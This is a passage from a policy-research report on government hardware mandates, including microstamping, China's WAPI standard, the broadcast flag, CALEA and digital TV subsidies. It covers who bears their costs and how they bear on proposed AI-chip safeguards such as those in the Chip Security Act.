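The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the part of the decision about revenue sharing and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. The Next Web's *Google loses final appeal over record €4.1 billion EU Android fine* (2026) reports that the Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal on 2 July 2026, leaving the company with no further appeal in the EU courts.

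The courts rejected Google's justifications for banning unapproved versions of Android. The Court of Justice accepted that the ban could restrict the market for rival versions and strengthen Google's position. It also held that the Commission did not always have to prove that a practice could drive out a competitor as efficient as Google. Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026), in *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, expect the court's reasoning to make similar cases easier to prove.

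The Google Android judgment doesn't prevent a platform owner from setting security standards. The case was about search, browsers and rival versions of Android, and the European Commission concluded that Google aimed to protect its search business. A requirement like Microsoft's 2016 TPM rule is probably easier to defend, because it has a plausible security purpose and applies only to PCs sold with Windows.

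A dominant AI company would face greater legal risk if it tried to control chips outside its own platform. For example, it might license essential software to a chip vendor only if the vendor put location checks in every chip it made, including those that didn't use the software. That condition would do more to make hardware uniform, but it would also resemble the promise Google demanded from phone makers. The company could argue that its purpose was public safety, and its case would be stronger if a government had required the feature by law.

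## When did manufacturers or trading partners defeat the condition?

California, China and the United States each threatened to keep products off a large market unless they met a hardware requirement. In 2013 California began requiring new pistol models to stamp a traceable code on every cartridge they fire. Ten years later, no manufacturer in the world made a pistol that did. China gave up a compulsory wireless-security standard in April 2004, six weeks before its deadline. A year later, a US court struck down a copy-protection rule for digital televisions eight weeks before it was due to take effect.

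### California's microstamping rule

Under California's Unsafe Handgun Act of 1999, a dealer can sell a new handgun only if the model is on a state list known as the roster. A certified laboratory tests each model first. Anyone who makes or sells an unlisted model in the state risks up to a year in jail, as the Ninth Circuit's *Pena v. Lindley* (2018) explains.

The state legislature added microstamping to the requirements in 2007. A microstamping pistol has tiny characters engraved inside it, usually on the firing pin, which stamp the gun's make, model and serial number on each cartridge case. Police could use a spent case from a crime scene to trace the gun without having it. The rule could take effect only once the state had certified that patents did not restrict the technology to a single manufacturer. The state certified this on 17 May 2013.

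No manufacturer complied with California's microstamping requirement, and no new semiautomatic pistol joined the state's handgun roster for almost a decade, according to the US District Court for the Central District of California in *Boland v. Bonta* (2023). The roster shrank from 1,273 handguns at the end of 2013 to 744 in March 2017. Microstamping may not explain every removal, because a model also drops off if nobody pays its annual fee. By March 2023 the total had risen to 832, probably because the state lists colour variants separately and does not require revolvers to microstamp.

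Manufacturers could refuse to add the feature because existing pistols were grandfathered. A pistol already on the roster could stay there without the feature as long as its maker paid the fee and the pistol didn't fail a retest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manufacturer earns $4 million a year from pistols in California and that microstamping would cost it $1 million a year. If refusing meant leaving the state, the manufacturer would comply. But if 85 percent of its customers will accept an older model, refusing costs it only $600,000 a year, so it keeps selling the old design. This is realistic because a pistol designed in 2005 still does most of what a buyer wants.

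Californians who wanted a newer model could try to buy one second-hand. The law exempted private sales and sales to police officers, some of whom resold their guns. One of the Boland plaintiffs testified that these pistols usually cost two or three times as much as a new one in another state.

### Could manufacturers have complied?

California had evidence that microstamping would add $3 to $10 to the cost of a gun. The Ninth Circuit relied on this in 2018 when it upheld the rule, saying that manufacturers could meet the standard but "have chosen not to". The court compared their protests with the car industry's long insistence that airbags weren't ready.

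Some evidence also supported the industry. Michael Beddow, a forensic firearms examiner who had studied microstamping as a graduate student, testified in the Boland case that manufacturers would have to adapt it to each model of pistol. Cat Outdoors' *A Sharpening Stone Defeats the Tech California Wants on Every New Pistol* (2026) reports that industry representatives put the cost at more than $200 a gun. It also describes an August 2026 letter to Congress from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. NIST found that nobody had run a large independent blind study of microstamping, and that a criminal could remove the code with a sharpening stone or replace the firing pin.

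It is hard to tell from outside how much of the refusal was for technical reasons. The manufacturers also declined to add two simpler safety features that California had required since 2007. One shows whether the gun is loaded, and the other stops it from firing without its magazine. By 2023 only 32 pistols on the roster had both. An industry witness said manufacturers would not spend money on such designs because buyers did not want them. This suggests many manufacturers would have refused microstamping even at $10 a gun.

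### How the refusal helped to defeat the rule in court

In 2022 the US Supreme Court changed the test for gun laws. A state now had to show that a restriction was consistent with the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms, and it was no longer enough that the restriction served an important purpose.

The district court applied this test in *Boland v. Bonta* in March 2023 and issued a preliminary injunction against microstamping and the two safety features. It reasoned that the rule heavily burdened buyers because no new pistols were available, which made the manufacturers' refusal to comply evidence against the law.

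Grandfathering weakened the state's defence as well. California argued that an injunction would let unsafe guns onto the market, but 800 of the 832 handguns on the roster already lacked the two safety features. Most of the state's police officers also carried pistols that were not on the roster. Soon afterwards, a second federal court, the US District Court for the Southern District of California, partly blocked the roster requirements in *Renna v. Bonta* (2023).

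California appealed in the Boland case. The Ninth Circuit let the state require the two safety features during the appeal but left the block on microstamping in place, according to CRPA's *New Handguns Added to California Roster Pursuant to Boland v. Bonta* (2026). CRPA, a gun owners' association and one of the plaintiffs, said the appeal was still undecided in September 2026. The state added 25 models to the roster that month, 20 of them from Smith & Wesson. In July, the US Justice Department had filed its own lawsuit, also seeking to end enforcement of the roster, according to *DOJ Challenges California's Sale Ban Glock-Style Handguns* (2026).

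CRPA credits the injunction for the new listings, but California's SB 452, signed in September 2023, had also removed microstamping from the roster requirements, according to the California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping*. So the old rule probably would not return even if the state won its appeal.

SB 452 replaced it with a rule for dealers that could start on 1 January 2028. It differs from the old one in two ways that address the manufacturers' refusal:

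- It would apply to every semiautomatic pistol made or delivered to a dealer from that date, including old designs.
- A dealer or gunsmith could install the marked part, so a manufacturer could not block the rule simply by leaving it out.

The new rule takes effect only if the state finds that the technology works and that the parts or finished guns are commercially available. The state made the first finding in July 2025, and the second is due by July 2027. The state was also supposed to fund at least one licensed parts maker by 1 July 2026, but Edwards (2026), in *California Microstamping Deadline Quietly Passes. What Happens Next?*, found no announcement that it had done so. If no company offers the parts at a reasonable price, the industry could defeat the new rule as well.

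### China's wireless standard

Early Wi-Fi equipment had weak encryption, and in 2003 China adopted its own security standard, WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure). On 26 November the authorities announced that from 1 December nobody could make, import or sell wireless networking equipment without WAPI in China. They then gave foreign companies until 1 June 2004 to comply.

The encryption algorithm was a state secret, and the government would share it only with selected Chinese companies. Gao (2008), in *WAPI*, counts 11, including Huawei and Lenovo, while Cromer (2005), in *China's WAPI Policy*, says there were two dozen. A foreign manufacturer had to reach an agreement with one of these companies, many of which were its competitors. The Chinese companies had no obligation to offer reasonable terms, and foreign firms feared that a partner would learn how their chips worked.

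Broadcom, then the largest maker of wireless networking chips, said in January 2004 that it might stay out of China rather than accept this risk. Intel announced in April that it had no plans to sell chips that supported WAPI. The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, threatened that its members would stop shipping wireless equipment to China.

China was poorly placed to test their threat. By April only one Chinese computer maker, Founder, had obtained certification for WAPI products. Officials told Gao that Founder's access points didn't work with existing Wi-Fi equipment and cost too much to make. If the government had enforced the deadline, Chinese customers would have had almost no wireless equipment to buy.

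The US government added to the pressure on China not to enforce WAPI. In March 2004 the secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative wrote to two Chinese vice premiers, calling WAPI a dangerous precedent for using standards as a trade barrier. Members of Congress wanted a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which China had joined in 2001. The threat was credible because the United States began a WTO dispute over China's tax on imported chips that same month.

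On 21 April China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely, revise the standard and work through international standards bodies, according to the US trade representative's office (USTR 2004). Gao reports that the United States promised in return to ease some restrictions on high-tech exports and to support China's bid for "market economy" status, which would have helped Chinese exporters in trade disputes.

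### What WTO rules require of a hardware mandate

The WTO never ruled on WAPI, but its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade explains why China's position was weak. The agreement allows compulsory product requirements if they meet several conditions:

- They must treat imports no less favourably than similar domestic products. WAPI applied to everyone, but only Chinese companies had direct access to the algorithm.
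- They must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective. National security counts as one, but China could have set a minimum level of security and let manufacturers choose how to reach it.
- They must use relevant international standards as a basis, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for the objective. China could point to real flaws in Wi-Fi's encryption, although engineers were already working on a replacement.
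- The government must generally notify other members in advance if a requirement departs from international standards and could significantly affect trade. It must also publish the requirement and normally give exporters time to adapt.

A government can also invoke the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods. The exception lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances, including trade in arms and military supplies, war, and other emergencies in international relations. In a 2019 dispute between Russia and Ukraine, a WTO panel held that panels can review whether such circumstances exist. The United States maintains that each country decides this for itself.

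It is unsettled whether that exception can also excuse a breach of the separate agreement on technical barriers. The question may have little practical effect for now, because the WTO's appeals body has not functioned since December 2019, and a country that loses a case can keep the ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal. A trading partner is therefore more likely to retaliate directly, for instance with tariffs or export restrictions.

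### WAPI's return in mobile phones

China tried other ways to promote WAPI. In December 2005 it told government bodies to favour domestic wireless technology in their purchases, which the agreement on technical barriers doesn't cover. It also asked for WAPI to be recognised as an international standard, but in March 2006 only eight of the 30 countries that voted supported it. A rival security standard for Wi-Fi won 24 of 31 votes.

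China also tried to require WAPI in phones. Every model needed type approval, and China had never approved one that could connect to the internet over Wi-Fi, so foreign manufacturers disabled Wi-Fi in the phones they sold there. In 2009 Chinese officials told the US government that they would approve Wi-Fi phones only if the phones also supported WAPI, though they acknowledged that no written rule required this. The United States objected in *Questions and Comments from the United States to China* (2009), a paper circulated by the World Trade Organization, and asked why Wi-Fi alone would be ineffective and why China had not published the requirement.

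This time manufacturers gave in and added WAPI. Apple had first sold iPhones in China without Wi-Fi, according to MacTech's *Apple tweaks iPhone for Chinese security protocol* (2010). MacTech's *Wi-Fi iPhone for China may be getting closer* (2010) reported that regulators licensed a new model with WAPI in July 2010. Dell also built WAPI into devices for China, according to the trade publication CIO.

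Complying had become easier, because a phone could support both WAPI and ordinary Wi-Fi. By 2006 China had also signalled that it would license the standard to foreign companies. Manufacturers probably had more to lose by refusing, since customers wanted Wi-Fi to avoid mobile data charges. The American objection was much the same as in 2004, but manufacturers were no longer backing it with threats to leave the market.

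### The broadcast flag

The broadcast flag was a digital code that a television station could include in its signal to limit copying. In 2003 the FCC ordered manufacturers to make digital television equipment obey the flag, so that viewers couldn't redistribute programmes over the internet. The rule was due to take effect on 1 July 2005.

Nine organisations representing libraries and consumers challenged the FCC's broadcast flag rule, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw it out on 6 May 2005 in *American Library Association v. FCC*. The court held that the FCC's general powers covered equipment only while it was sending or receiving a signal, whereas the flag affected a television only after the broadcast had arrived. It did not decide whether the flag was a good idea.

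The FCC could not point to a specific law that authorised the rule, so it relied entirely on its "ancillary jurisdiction", an implied power to take steps that help it carry out its duties. To use that power, the FCC must show that its general authority covers the subject and that the rule is reasonably related to a duty Congress has given it. The flag rule failed the first test, so the court did not need to consider the second.

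Congress could have revived the broadcast flag by law, but it never did. The FCC lost a similar argument in 2013 over rules on how television providers could encode programmes to restrict copying. Courthouse News Service reported the judges' view that ancillary jurisdiction is not "unrestrained authority".

The ruling suggests that an agency could have trouble defending rules that control what a chip does after its sale. For example, the FCC can require a server to limit its radio interference, but that power would be a weak basis for requiring the processor to report its location or the computation it performs.

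### What the successful rules had in common

A market-access condition works only if a manufacturer loses more by refusing than by complying, as with the DVD licence. A large market does not guarantee this. China's market was already large in 2004, but Broadcom and Intel had to weigh sales there against keeping the design secrets that protected their business everywhere.

Manufacturers can refuse a hardware mandate more easily when their older products are exempt, because they can keep selling them. UN Regulation 155 avoided this problem by setting a date after which even old car designs needed approval. Microsoft's 2016 TPM rule had no such date, but the feature still spread because PC makers replace their models every year or two. An exemption weakens a mandate most when the old product remains a good substitute for the new one, as older pistols did.

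The condition must also withstand retaliation from trading partners. Other governments had little reason to object to the EU's USB-C rule, because it named a published international standard and applied equally to European manufacturers. But it was a fairly mild test, since adding the port cost foreign companies little. A rule that gave one country's firms or officials control over a feature in everyone's AI chips would more closely resemble China's WAPI mandate.

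The broadcast flag and caption decoder rules came from the same agency, and both required television manufacturers to make sets respond to data hidden in the signal. The broadcast flag failed because the agency lacked clear legal authority to impose it, while Congress had required the caption decoder by law.

In both the microstamping and WAPI cases, customers also could buy no practical product that met the rule when it was due to take effect. Television makers, by contrast, could adapt the decoder boxes that viewers already used. A government that sets a deadline before the technology is ready gives manufacturers a plausible reason to refuse together, and it may then have to back down or leave customers with nothing to buy. For AI chips, this risk is greater with tamper-resistant metering, which still needs research, than with software-based location checks.

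## Who paid for the required hardware?

Governments have mostly paid to change equipment that people already owned and left the cost of new equipment to manufacturers and buyers. Three US programmes broadly followed this pattern. One prepared telephone networks for wiretaps, another helped households keep their old televisions working, and the latest replaces Chinese equipment in communications networks. For new products, how much buyers pay depends partly on how many competing manufacturers must follow the mandate.

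### Wiretaps: paying for old telephone switches

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) required telephone companies to make sure the police could still tap calls as technology changed. Companies had to be able to isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to investigators with legal authority, and equipment manufacturers had to supply the features this required.

Before the Act passed, the industry expected compliance to cost $3 billion to $5 billion, while the director of the FBI estimated $500 million to $1 billion. Neither side generally had a formal engineering analysis to support its figures, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's 2004 audit, *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. Congress authorised $500 million as a compromise.

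Under the Act, who paid depended on when the equipment was installed. The government could reimburse telephone companies for modifying equipment they had installed by 1 January 1995. If it didn't pay, the law treated that equipment as compliant until the company replaced or significantly upgraded it. The companies had to pay for later equipment themselves, unless the FCC found that compliance wasn't reasonably achievable. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006) confirmed that the companies were generally responsible for these later costs.

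The FBI spent most of the money on software licences. It bought them in bulk from the manufacturers and let telephone companies use the software free of charge. The manufacturers first asked for $734 million and settled for about $447 million. But they refused to provide adequate cost data, so auditors couldn't tell whether the lower price was reasonable.

The telephone companies still had to activate the software, and the FBI thought their quotes for this work were exorbitant. Three of the quotes together exceeded what Congress had authorised for the whole programme. By the end of 2007 the FBI had spent $451.7 million on licences and only $7.5 million on deployment, activation and testing, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008). Congress took back $40.3 million that year, nearly all the money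 left.

The 1995 cut-off seems to have made a large difference. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006) reports on the switches, the computers that route calls, at five companies with wired networks. The companies said that all 1,285 of their post-1995 switches complied, but only 39 percent of their 4,135 older ones did. One company had made none of its 1,900 older switches compliant, while another had finished all 634. The companies that still had noncompliant switches said they were waiting for the FBI to pay.

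These are the companies' own figures, and they are hard to reconcile with the FBI's estimate that only 10 to 20 percent of wired switches had the software turned on. The law didn't require companies to report their progress, so neither the FBI nor the FCC knew the true number. The gap between old and new switches does fit the companies' incentives. They could leave an old switch alone until the government paid, but once any extension had run out, they risked a court order and a penalty of up to $10,000 a day for a new switch that didn't comply.

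CALEA does not fully fit the general pattern. Companies could also install the free software on newer switches, so taxpayers subsidised some new equipment too.

### Digital television: tuners for new sets, coupons for old ones

When the United States moved to digital broadcasting, older televisions needed a converter to receive the new signals. Few people were buying digital tuners, so broadcasters had little reason to make attractive digital programmes. In 2002 the FCC ordered manufacturers to build a digital tuner into every new television with a screen of 13 inches or more. The order took effect in stages between July 2004 and July 2007, starting with the largest sets.

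Manufacturers and buyers had to pay for these tuners. The Consumer Electronics Association (CEA), a trade group, challenged the order in court. It pointed out that 85 percent of households had cable or satellite television, and said these households would pay for a tuner they would never use.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in October 2003. In *Consumer Electronics Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, Roberts (2003) wrote for the court that the FCC "may impose costs on consumers for features they do not want". The FCC's authority came from the 1962 law on UHF reception, a firmer basis than it later had for the broadcast flag. Buyers could avoid the cost by choosing a monitor without a broadcast tuner.

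The court also accepted that mass production would make tuners cheaper. The earlier two-vendor example left out this benefit of binding every manufacturer. If a feature costs less to make in large numbers, a mandate can reduce its unit cost below what any single manufacturer would have paid alone.

Congress created a $1.5 billion subsidy to help households buy converter boxes for old televisions. Each household could request two $40 coupons, according to NTIA's *Outside the Box* (2010). NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that ran the programme, kept the boxes cheap by refusing to certify any with extras such as a hard drive or a DVD player. Most boxes cost between $40 and $70, so a household with a coupon paid at most $30 for one of these, before any sales tax.

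Any household could apply, whatever its income. Nobody had a list of homes that relied on an aerial, and a means test would have taken too long to set up. NTIA did reserve $450 million for households that certified they had no pay television.

On 15 January 2009, a month before analogue broadcasts were due to end, the converter coupon programme had no funds available and a waiting list of more than 2.1 million coupons, according to TVTechnology's *NTIA statistics reveal status of DTV converter coupon program*. The government had paid out only about $757 million. Much of the rest was committed to coupons that people had ordered but not used, each of which was valid for 90 days. Congress moved the broadcasting deadline from 17 February to 12 June and added $650 million, which cleared a backlog that had grown to more than four million coupons.

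Consumers redeemed almost 35 million of the 64.1 million coupons. The redeemed coupons were worth about $1.4 billion, and the original coupon budget, which NTIA put at $1.34 billion, would have covered nearly all of them. TVTechnology's *DTV Converter Box Coupon Program Officially Ends* reported that about $455 million was still available when the programme ended. The January shortage was therefore mostly a problem of timing, since the programme had to hold money for millions of coupons that people never used.

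### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

The FCC also reimburses communications companies for removing, replacing and disposing of Huawei and ZTE equipment in their networks. Congress provided $1.9 billion at first, but the approved cost estimates came to $4.98 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The FCC could therefore allocate only about 39.5 percent of those costs, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* reported. Companies said the funding shortfall and shortages of labour and equipment were delaying their work.

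In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury, enough to cover all the approved costs of companies with up to two million customers. Level 3 Communications, whose applications the FCC had earlier denied for lack of funds, received 29.79 percent of its approved costs.

By mid-June 2026, five weeks after the main deadline, companies had certified 53 of 126 projects as complete. Most of the others had received extensions. The FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims by the end of May, about 30 percent of the original estimates. Much of the work was still unfinished, so the programme may still cost as much as expected.

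The FCC (2026) announced in September that it had repaid the loan, partly with proceeds from a June auction of radio spectrum. An earlier spectrum auction had paid for the television coupons. In both cases, selling spectrum made it easier for the government to afford the hardware subsidy.

The programme covers only equipment in communications networks, so it did not help installers left with unsold Hikvision cameras when the FCC restricted their sale.

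### Why public money went to old equipment

| Programme | Equipment already in use | New equipment |
|---|---|---|
| CALEA | Government spent about $450 million, mainly on software licences | Telephone companies were responsible, but could use the free software |
| Digital television | Government paid up to $40 for each converter box | Manufacturers and buyers paid for built-in tuners |
| Huawei and ZTE replacement | Government reimbursed eligible companies | Buyers paid for permitted brands |

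A manufacturer can include the cost of a required feature in the price of its next product, which buyers can see before they decide. Someone who already owns lawful equipment can't weigh the cost of a new requirement before buying. Adding a feature later also tends to cost more than building it in from the start. A government can avoid the cost of retrofitting by grandfathering old products, as California did with pistols, but those products stay in use without the feature.

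A promise to pay gives owners a reason to wait for the money, as the telephone companies did with their older switches, and the work can stall if the budget is too small. The payment also has to cover everything needed to make the feature work. The FBI bought software for thousands of switches but paid for very little of the activation, so much of the software went unused.

Compensating owners would take little public money if a rule applied only to new AI chips, but could be far more expensive if it also covered chips already in data centres. If the feature required a new circuit, the owner would have to replace the whole chip, and full compensation would approach the price of a new one.

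### How much of the cost reaches buyers?

In a competitive market, no seller is large enough to set the price. If a rule adds the same cost to every unit, the share that buyers pay is:

**pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + absolute demand elasticity)**

Supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase their output when the price rises by 1 percent. Demand elasticity is the percentage change in purchases for the same price rise. It is normally negative, so the formula uses its absolute value, which drops the minus sign.

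If a feature adds $100 to the cost of each unit and the price rises by *x* dollars, sellers keep $100 − *x* less on each unit and buyers pay *x* more. Sellers reduce their output and buyers reduce their purchases in proportion to these amounts, and the price settles where the two reductions match. With a supply elasticity of 3 and an absolute demand elasticity of 1, that means 3 × (100 − *x*) = 1 × *x*, so *x* is 75. Buyers pay $75 of the cost and sellers pay $25.

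Whichever side of the market is less able to adjust to a price change pays more of the cost of required hardware. When memory or packaging is scarce, AI chip vendors can't increase output much, even at higher prices. With a supply elasticity of 0.2 and an absolute demand elasticity of 0.8, the price would rise by only a fifth of the added cost, because vendors would already be charging what buyers were willing to pay for a nearly fixed number of chips. Buyers would pay more of the cost as suppliers added capacity, and all of it if sellers could produce any quantity at the same unit cost.

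Buyers and sellers share the benefit of a subsidy, so the companies that sold converter boxes may have kept part of each $40 coupon by charging more than they otherwise would have.

### Three chip vendors and a $300 feature

The competitive formula fits AI chips poorly because a few vendors make most of the sales. A common alternative is the Cournot model, in which each vendor chooses how many chips to make, taking its rivals' output as given, and the price depends on their total output. In a simple version, the chips are identical and each vendor's unit cost is constant.

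1. Demand is linear, so the price is *P* = *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is total output and *a* and *b* are constants.
2. A vendor with unit cost *k* and output *q* earns the most when *P* − *k* = *bq*. Beyond that point, an extra chip would lower the price of all its other chips by more than it brought in.
3. Adding this equation up for all *n* vendors gives *nP* − *K* = *bQ*, where *K* is the sum of their unit costs.
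4. Because *bQ* equals *a* − *P*, the price is *P* = (*a* + *K*) ÷ (*n* + 1).

A rule that adds a cost *c* to every vendor's chips raises *K* by *nc* and the price by *nc* ÷ (*n* + 1). If the rule applies to only one vendor, the price rises by *c* ÷ (*n* + 1).

Suppose there are three vendors and the required feature costs $300 a chip. If the rule applies to all three, the price rises by $225 and each vendor's margin (price minus unit cost) falls by $75. If it applies to only one, the price rises by $75, that vendor's margin falls by $225, and each rival's margin rises by $75.

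The table adds some invented figures. Before the rule, each vendor sells 1,000 chips at $10,000 each, and each chip costs $7,500 to make.

| Vendors bound | Price | Total sales | Profit of each bound vendor | Profit of each unbound vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | 3,000 | – | $2.50 million |
| One | $10,075 | 2,970 | $2.07 million | $2.65 million |
| Two | $10,150 | 2,940 | $2.21 million | $2.81 million |
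| All three | $10,225 | 2,910 | $2.35 million | – |

A vendor bound alone loses 17 percent of its profit, compared with 6 percent when the rule binds everyone, so it has good reason to lobby for extending the rule to its rivals. But the last vendor outside the rule has even more reason to stay out. It earns $2.81 million while the other two are bound and would earn $2.35 million if it joined them.

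Buyers here purchase 3 percent fewer chips when the rule applies to every vendor, whereas total purchases stayed the same in the earlier two-vendor example. The vendors absorb a quarter of the added cost on each chip they sell.

The number of vendors also affects how much of the cost is passed on to buyers. A monopolist facing linear demand passes on half of a cost increase, while ten equal competitors pass on 91 percent. The monopolist passes on less, despite having more power over its price, because it can give up part of its large margin to keep its sales. Competition has already reduced the margins of the ten, so they have less to give up.

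Real AI chips are not identical, so a vendor whose customers depend on its software might lose fewer sales than the model implies if it alone had to add the feature. It would also lose fewer if its rivals lacked the manufacturing capacity to take those sales, and more if customers disliked the feature. The exact dollar amounts depend on the model's assumptions, so the model is most useful for showing how the burden changes as the rule binds more vendors.

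### What safety equipment added to the cost of cars

Cars provide one of the longest records of what required equipment costs. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, began evaluating the cost of its standards in 1975. Its contractors take representative vehicles apart and estimate how much each standard added to their cost and weight. The latest estimates cover model years 1968 to 2019.

In *Cost per life saved by the federal motor vehicle safety standards*, Kahane found that a core group of safety technologies added about $11.35 billion to the cost of new cars and light trucks in the 2002 model year, or about $670 for each of roughly 17 million vehicles. He estimated that the same technologies saved 20,851 lives in 2002, at a cost of about $544,000 per life. The cost covers only new vehicles, while the estimate of lives saved covers vehicles of all ages on the road that year.

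The $670 is an estimate, not a measured price increase. According to a presentation by NHTSA, contractors estimate the direct cost of making the equipment, and the agency marks this up to the retail price level. This method in effect assumes that buyers pay the full cost, so it can't show whether manufacturers absorbed some of it, as the vendors do in the Cournot model. Actual car prices wouldn't easily show this either, because manufacturers change many other things about a car from year to year.

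The NHTSA estimates up to 2012 also include equipment that manufacturers added voluntarily before a standard required it, so the full amount overstates the cost of regulation. However, some manufacturers may have added equipment early because they expected a rule.

Buyers pay part of the cost of required equipment after purchase, through fuel. Safety equipment added about 20 pounds to a car in 1968 and 171 pounds by 2012, and a heavier car uses more fuel. NHTSA includes that fuel when it compares the costs of its standards with their benefits. An AI chip feature could also have a running cost if it used extra power or slowed the chip down. For a chip that runs almost constantly for several years, the running cost could exceed a $300 manufacturing cost.

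### How accurate are cost forecasts?

Companies usually know more than regulators about what a feature will cost, but they have a reason to exaggerate the cost. Before CALEA passed, the telecommunications industry predicted costs of at least $3 billion. Its estimates from 1998 and 1999 came to $1.3 billion. The auditors doubted that anyone could calculate the full cost very precisely, so we can't tell which figure was closer.

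Forecasts for digital tuners varied even more. Manufacturers' and broadcasters' estimates of the initial cost ranged from $169 to $250 a television. Consultants working for broadcasters predicted a cost of $16 in 2007, while three manufacturers predicted $50 to $75. CEA expected the cost to stay at about $200 for the foreseeable future. The FCC rejected the highest and lowest figures and relied on the three manufacturers' estimates. Roberts described the FCC's analysis as "hardly a model of thorough consideration", but the court accepted it because all the available evidence was weak.

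The government predicted the price of converter boxes more accurately. It expected them to cost about $50, and they went on sale for $40 to $70. They were simple devices that NTIA had specified itself, and many manufacturers competed to make them.

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the forecast and actual costs of 28 regulations. The forecast of the total cost was too high for 14 of them and too low for only three. But forecasts of the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were often accurate. For rules from the US environmental and workplace safety agencies, they were too low about as often as too high.

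One reason for the difference was that some rules achieved less than regulators had expected, partly because not everyone complied. A low total cost can therefore be a sign that a rule fell short. CALEA's activation costs, for example, stayed low partly because many telephone companies hadn't activated the software. For an AI chip rule, comparing the forecast and actual cost of each working feature would be more informative than comparing total spending.

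### Licence fees and the royalty on digital recorders

Private licensing bodies set design rules and charge manufacturers for access. DVD CCA and the company that licenses HDCP, the protection for digital video connections, have each charged annual fees of roughly $15,000. One such fee comes to about 1.5 cents a device for a manufacturer that sells a million devices a year, and $15 a device for one that sells 1,000.

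The licensor of HDMI, a video connector that often carries films protected by HDCP, charged a royalty of 5 cents on each device with the HDMI logo, or 4 cents if the device also included HDCP. This discount for copy protection probably persuaded very few manufacturers, because they already needed HDCP to handle protected films.

Congress combined a hardware mandate with a much larger payment in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Record companies feared people would use digital tape recorders to make perfect copies of music. The Act banned importing, making or distributing digital audio recorders without the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent. This system let people copy an original recording but stopped them from making digital copies of that copy.

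The manufacturer or importer also had to pay a royalty of 2 percent of the price at which it first sold each recorder. The minimum was $1, and the maximum was normally $8, or $12 for a device that contained more than one recorder. For example:

- A $40 recorder owed $1, because 2 percent would have been only 80 cents.
- A $200 recorder owed $4.
- A $1,000 recorder owed $8, because 2 percent would have been $20.

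The royalty went to the music industry, including record companies, performers, songwriters and music publishers, as compensation for copying that the hardware still allowed. It didn't help manufacturers pay for the copy controls. Because it applied to every unit, manufacturers could be expected to pass part of it on to buyers, as they would with the cost of a component.

The Audio Home Recording Act soon lost much of its importance because it didn't cover ordinary computers. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit held that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, fell outside the Act as well, since it copied music from a computer's hard drive. Its manufacturer therefore owed no royalty and didn't have to include the Act's copy controls. A charge on AI chips would face a similar problem if the law defined the product so narrowly that vendors could design around the definition.

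### Who should pay for checking components?

The FCC's July 2026 order, which bans certain chips from listed companies in new devices, requires manufacturers to find out who made their components. In *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), the FCC called the device maker "the more appropriate party to bear these costs". It reasoned that a router buyer can't inspect the chips inside, while the manufacturer chooses them. If the manufacturer saves money by skipping the checks, its customers bear the risk of surveillance or disruption.

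It makes sense for the manufacturer to do the checking, because it can check a design once for all units, but that doesn't settle who ultimately pays. The FCC considered banning all components from listed companies and rejected the idea partly because manufacturers would pass the higher costs on to consumers. Manufacturers could also pass on some of the costs of the narrower ban.

The FCC estimated that the whole order would cost no more than $300 million at the start and less than $40 million a year after that. Almost all of this comes from the requirement to display FCC IDs online:

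- The agency assumed that 1,500 marketplaces would each spend about $191,000 to change their systems, a total of $287 million.
- It expected sellers to spend about $37 million a year adding the IDs to their listings.

The FCC didn't estimate the cost of redesigning products or replacing banned chips. It expected few companies to need to do this, but said it was unclear which ones. The $300 million estimate is therefore little help in judging the cost of the component ban.

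A manufacturer's initial check of its supply chain is largely a fixed cost, which doesn't grow with the number of units sold. In the Cournot model, a fixed cost doesn't affect the price unless it drives a manufacturer out of the market, because it doesn't change the most profitable level of output. Manufacturers pay it out of their profits, which are smaller for small manufacturers.

If checking the supply chain for an AI chip cost $2 million, a vendor that sold a million chips would pay $2 per chip. A vendor that made 20,000, as FuriosaAI planned to do in 2026, would pay $100 per chip. A government could reduce the smaller vendor's disadvantage by sharing the results of its own checks on suppliers that several vendors use, or by funding the checks with a charge on every chip sold.

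## Which AI chip vendors would a US export condition bind?

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would bar companies from shipping advanced AI chips abroad without a safeguard that can reveal smuggling. This market-access condition applies to exports, whereas the EU's USB-C and car rules apply to sale or registration within the EU. The Act would bind Nvidia, AMD and every other vendor whose shipments are subject to US export law. But recent versions of the bill would let vendors comply in different ways, and much of the world's AI hardware would fall outside it.

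### What counts as an export

Three kinds of event would trigger the requirement. Their definitions come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on exports with both civilian and military uses:

- An export sends a chip out of the United States.
- A re-export sends a chip that US export law covers from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer gives a chip a new user or a new use within the same foreign country.

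Suppose AMD exports chips from the United States to a data centre company in Malaysia. The chips need a safeguard for that shipment. If the company later sells some of them to a buyer in Thailand, that is a re-export, and if it sells them to another Malaysian company, that is an in-country transfer. Either sale would trigger the requirement again.

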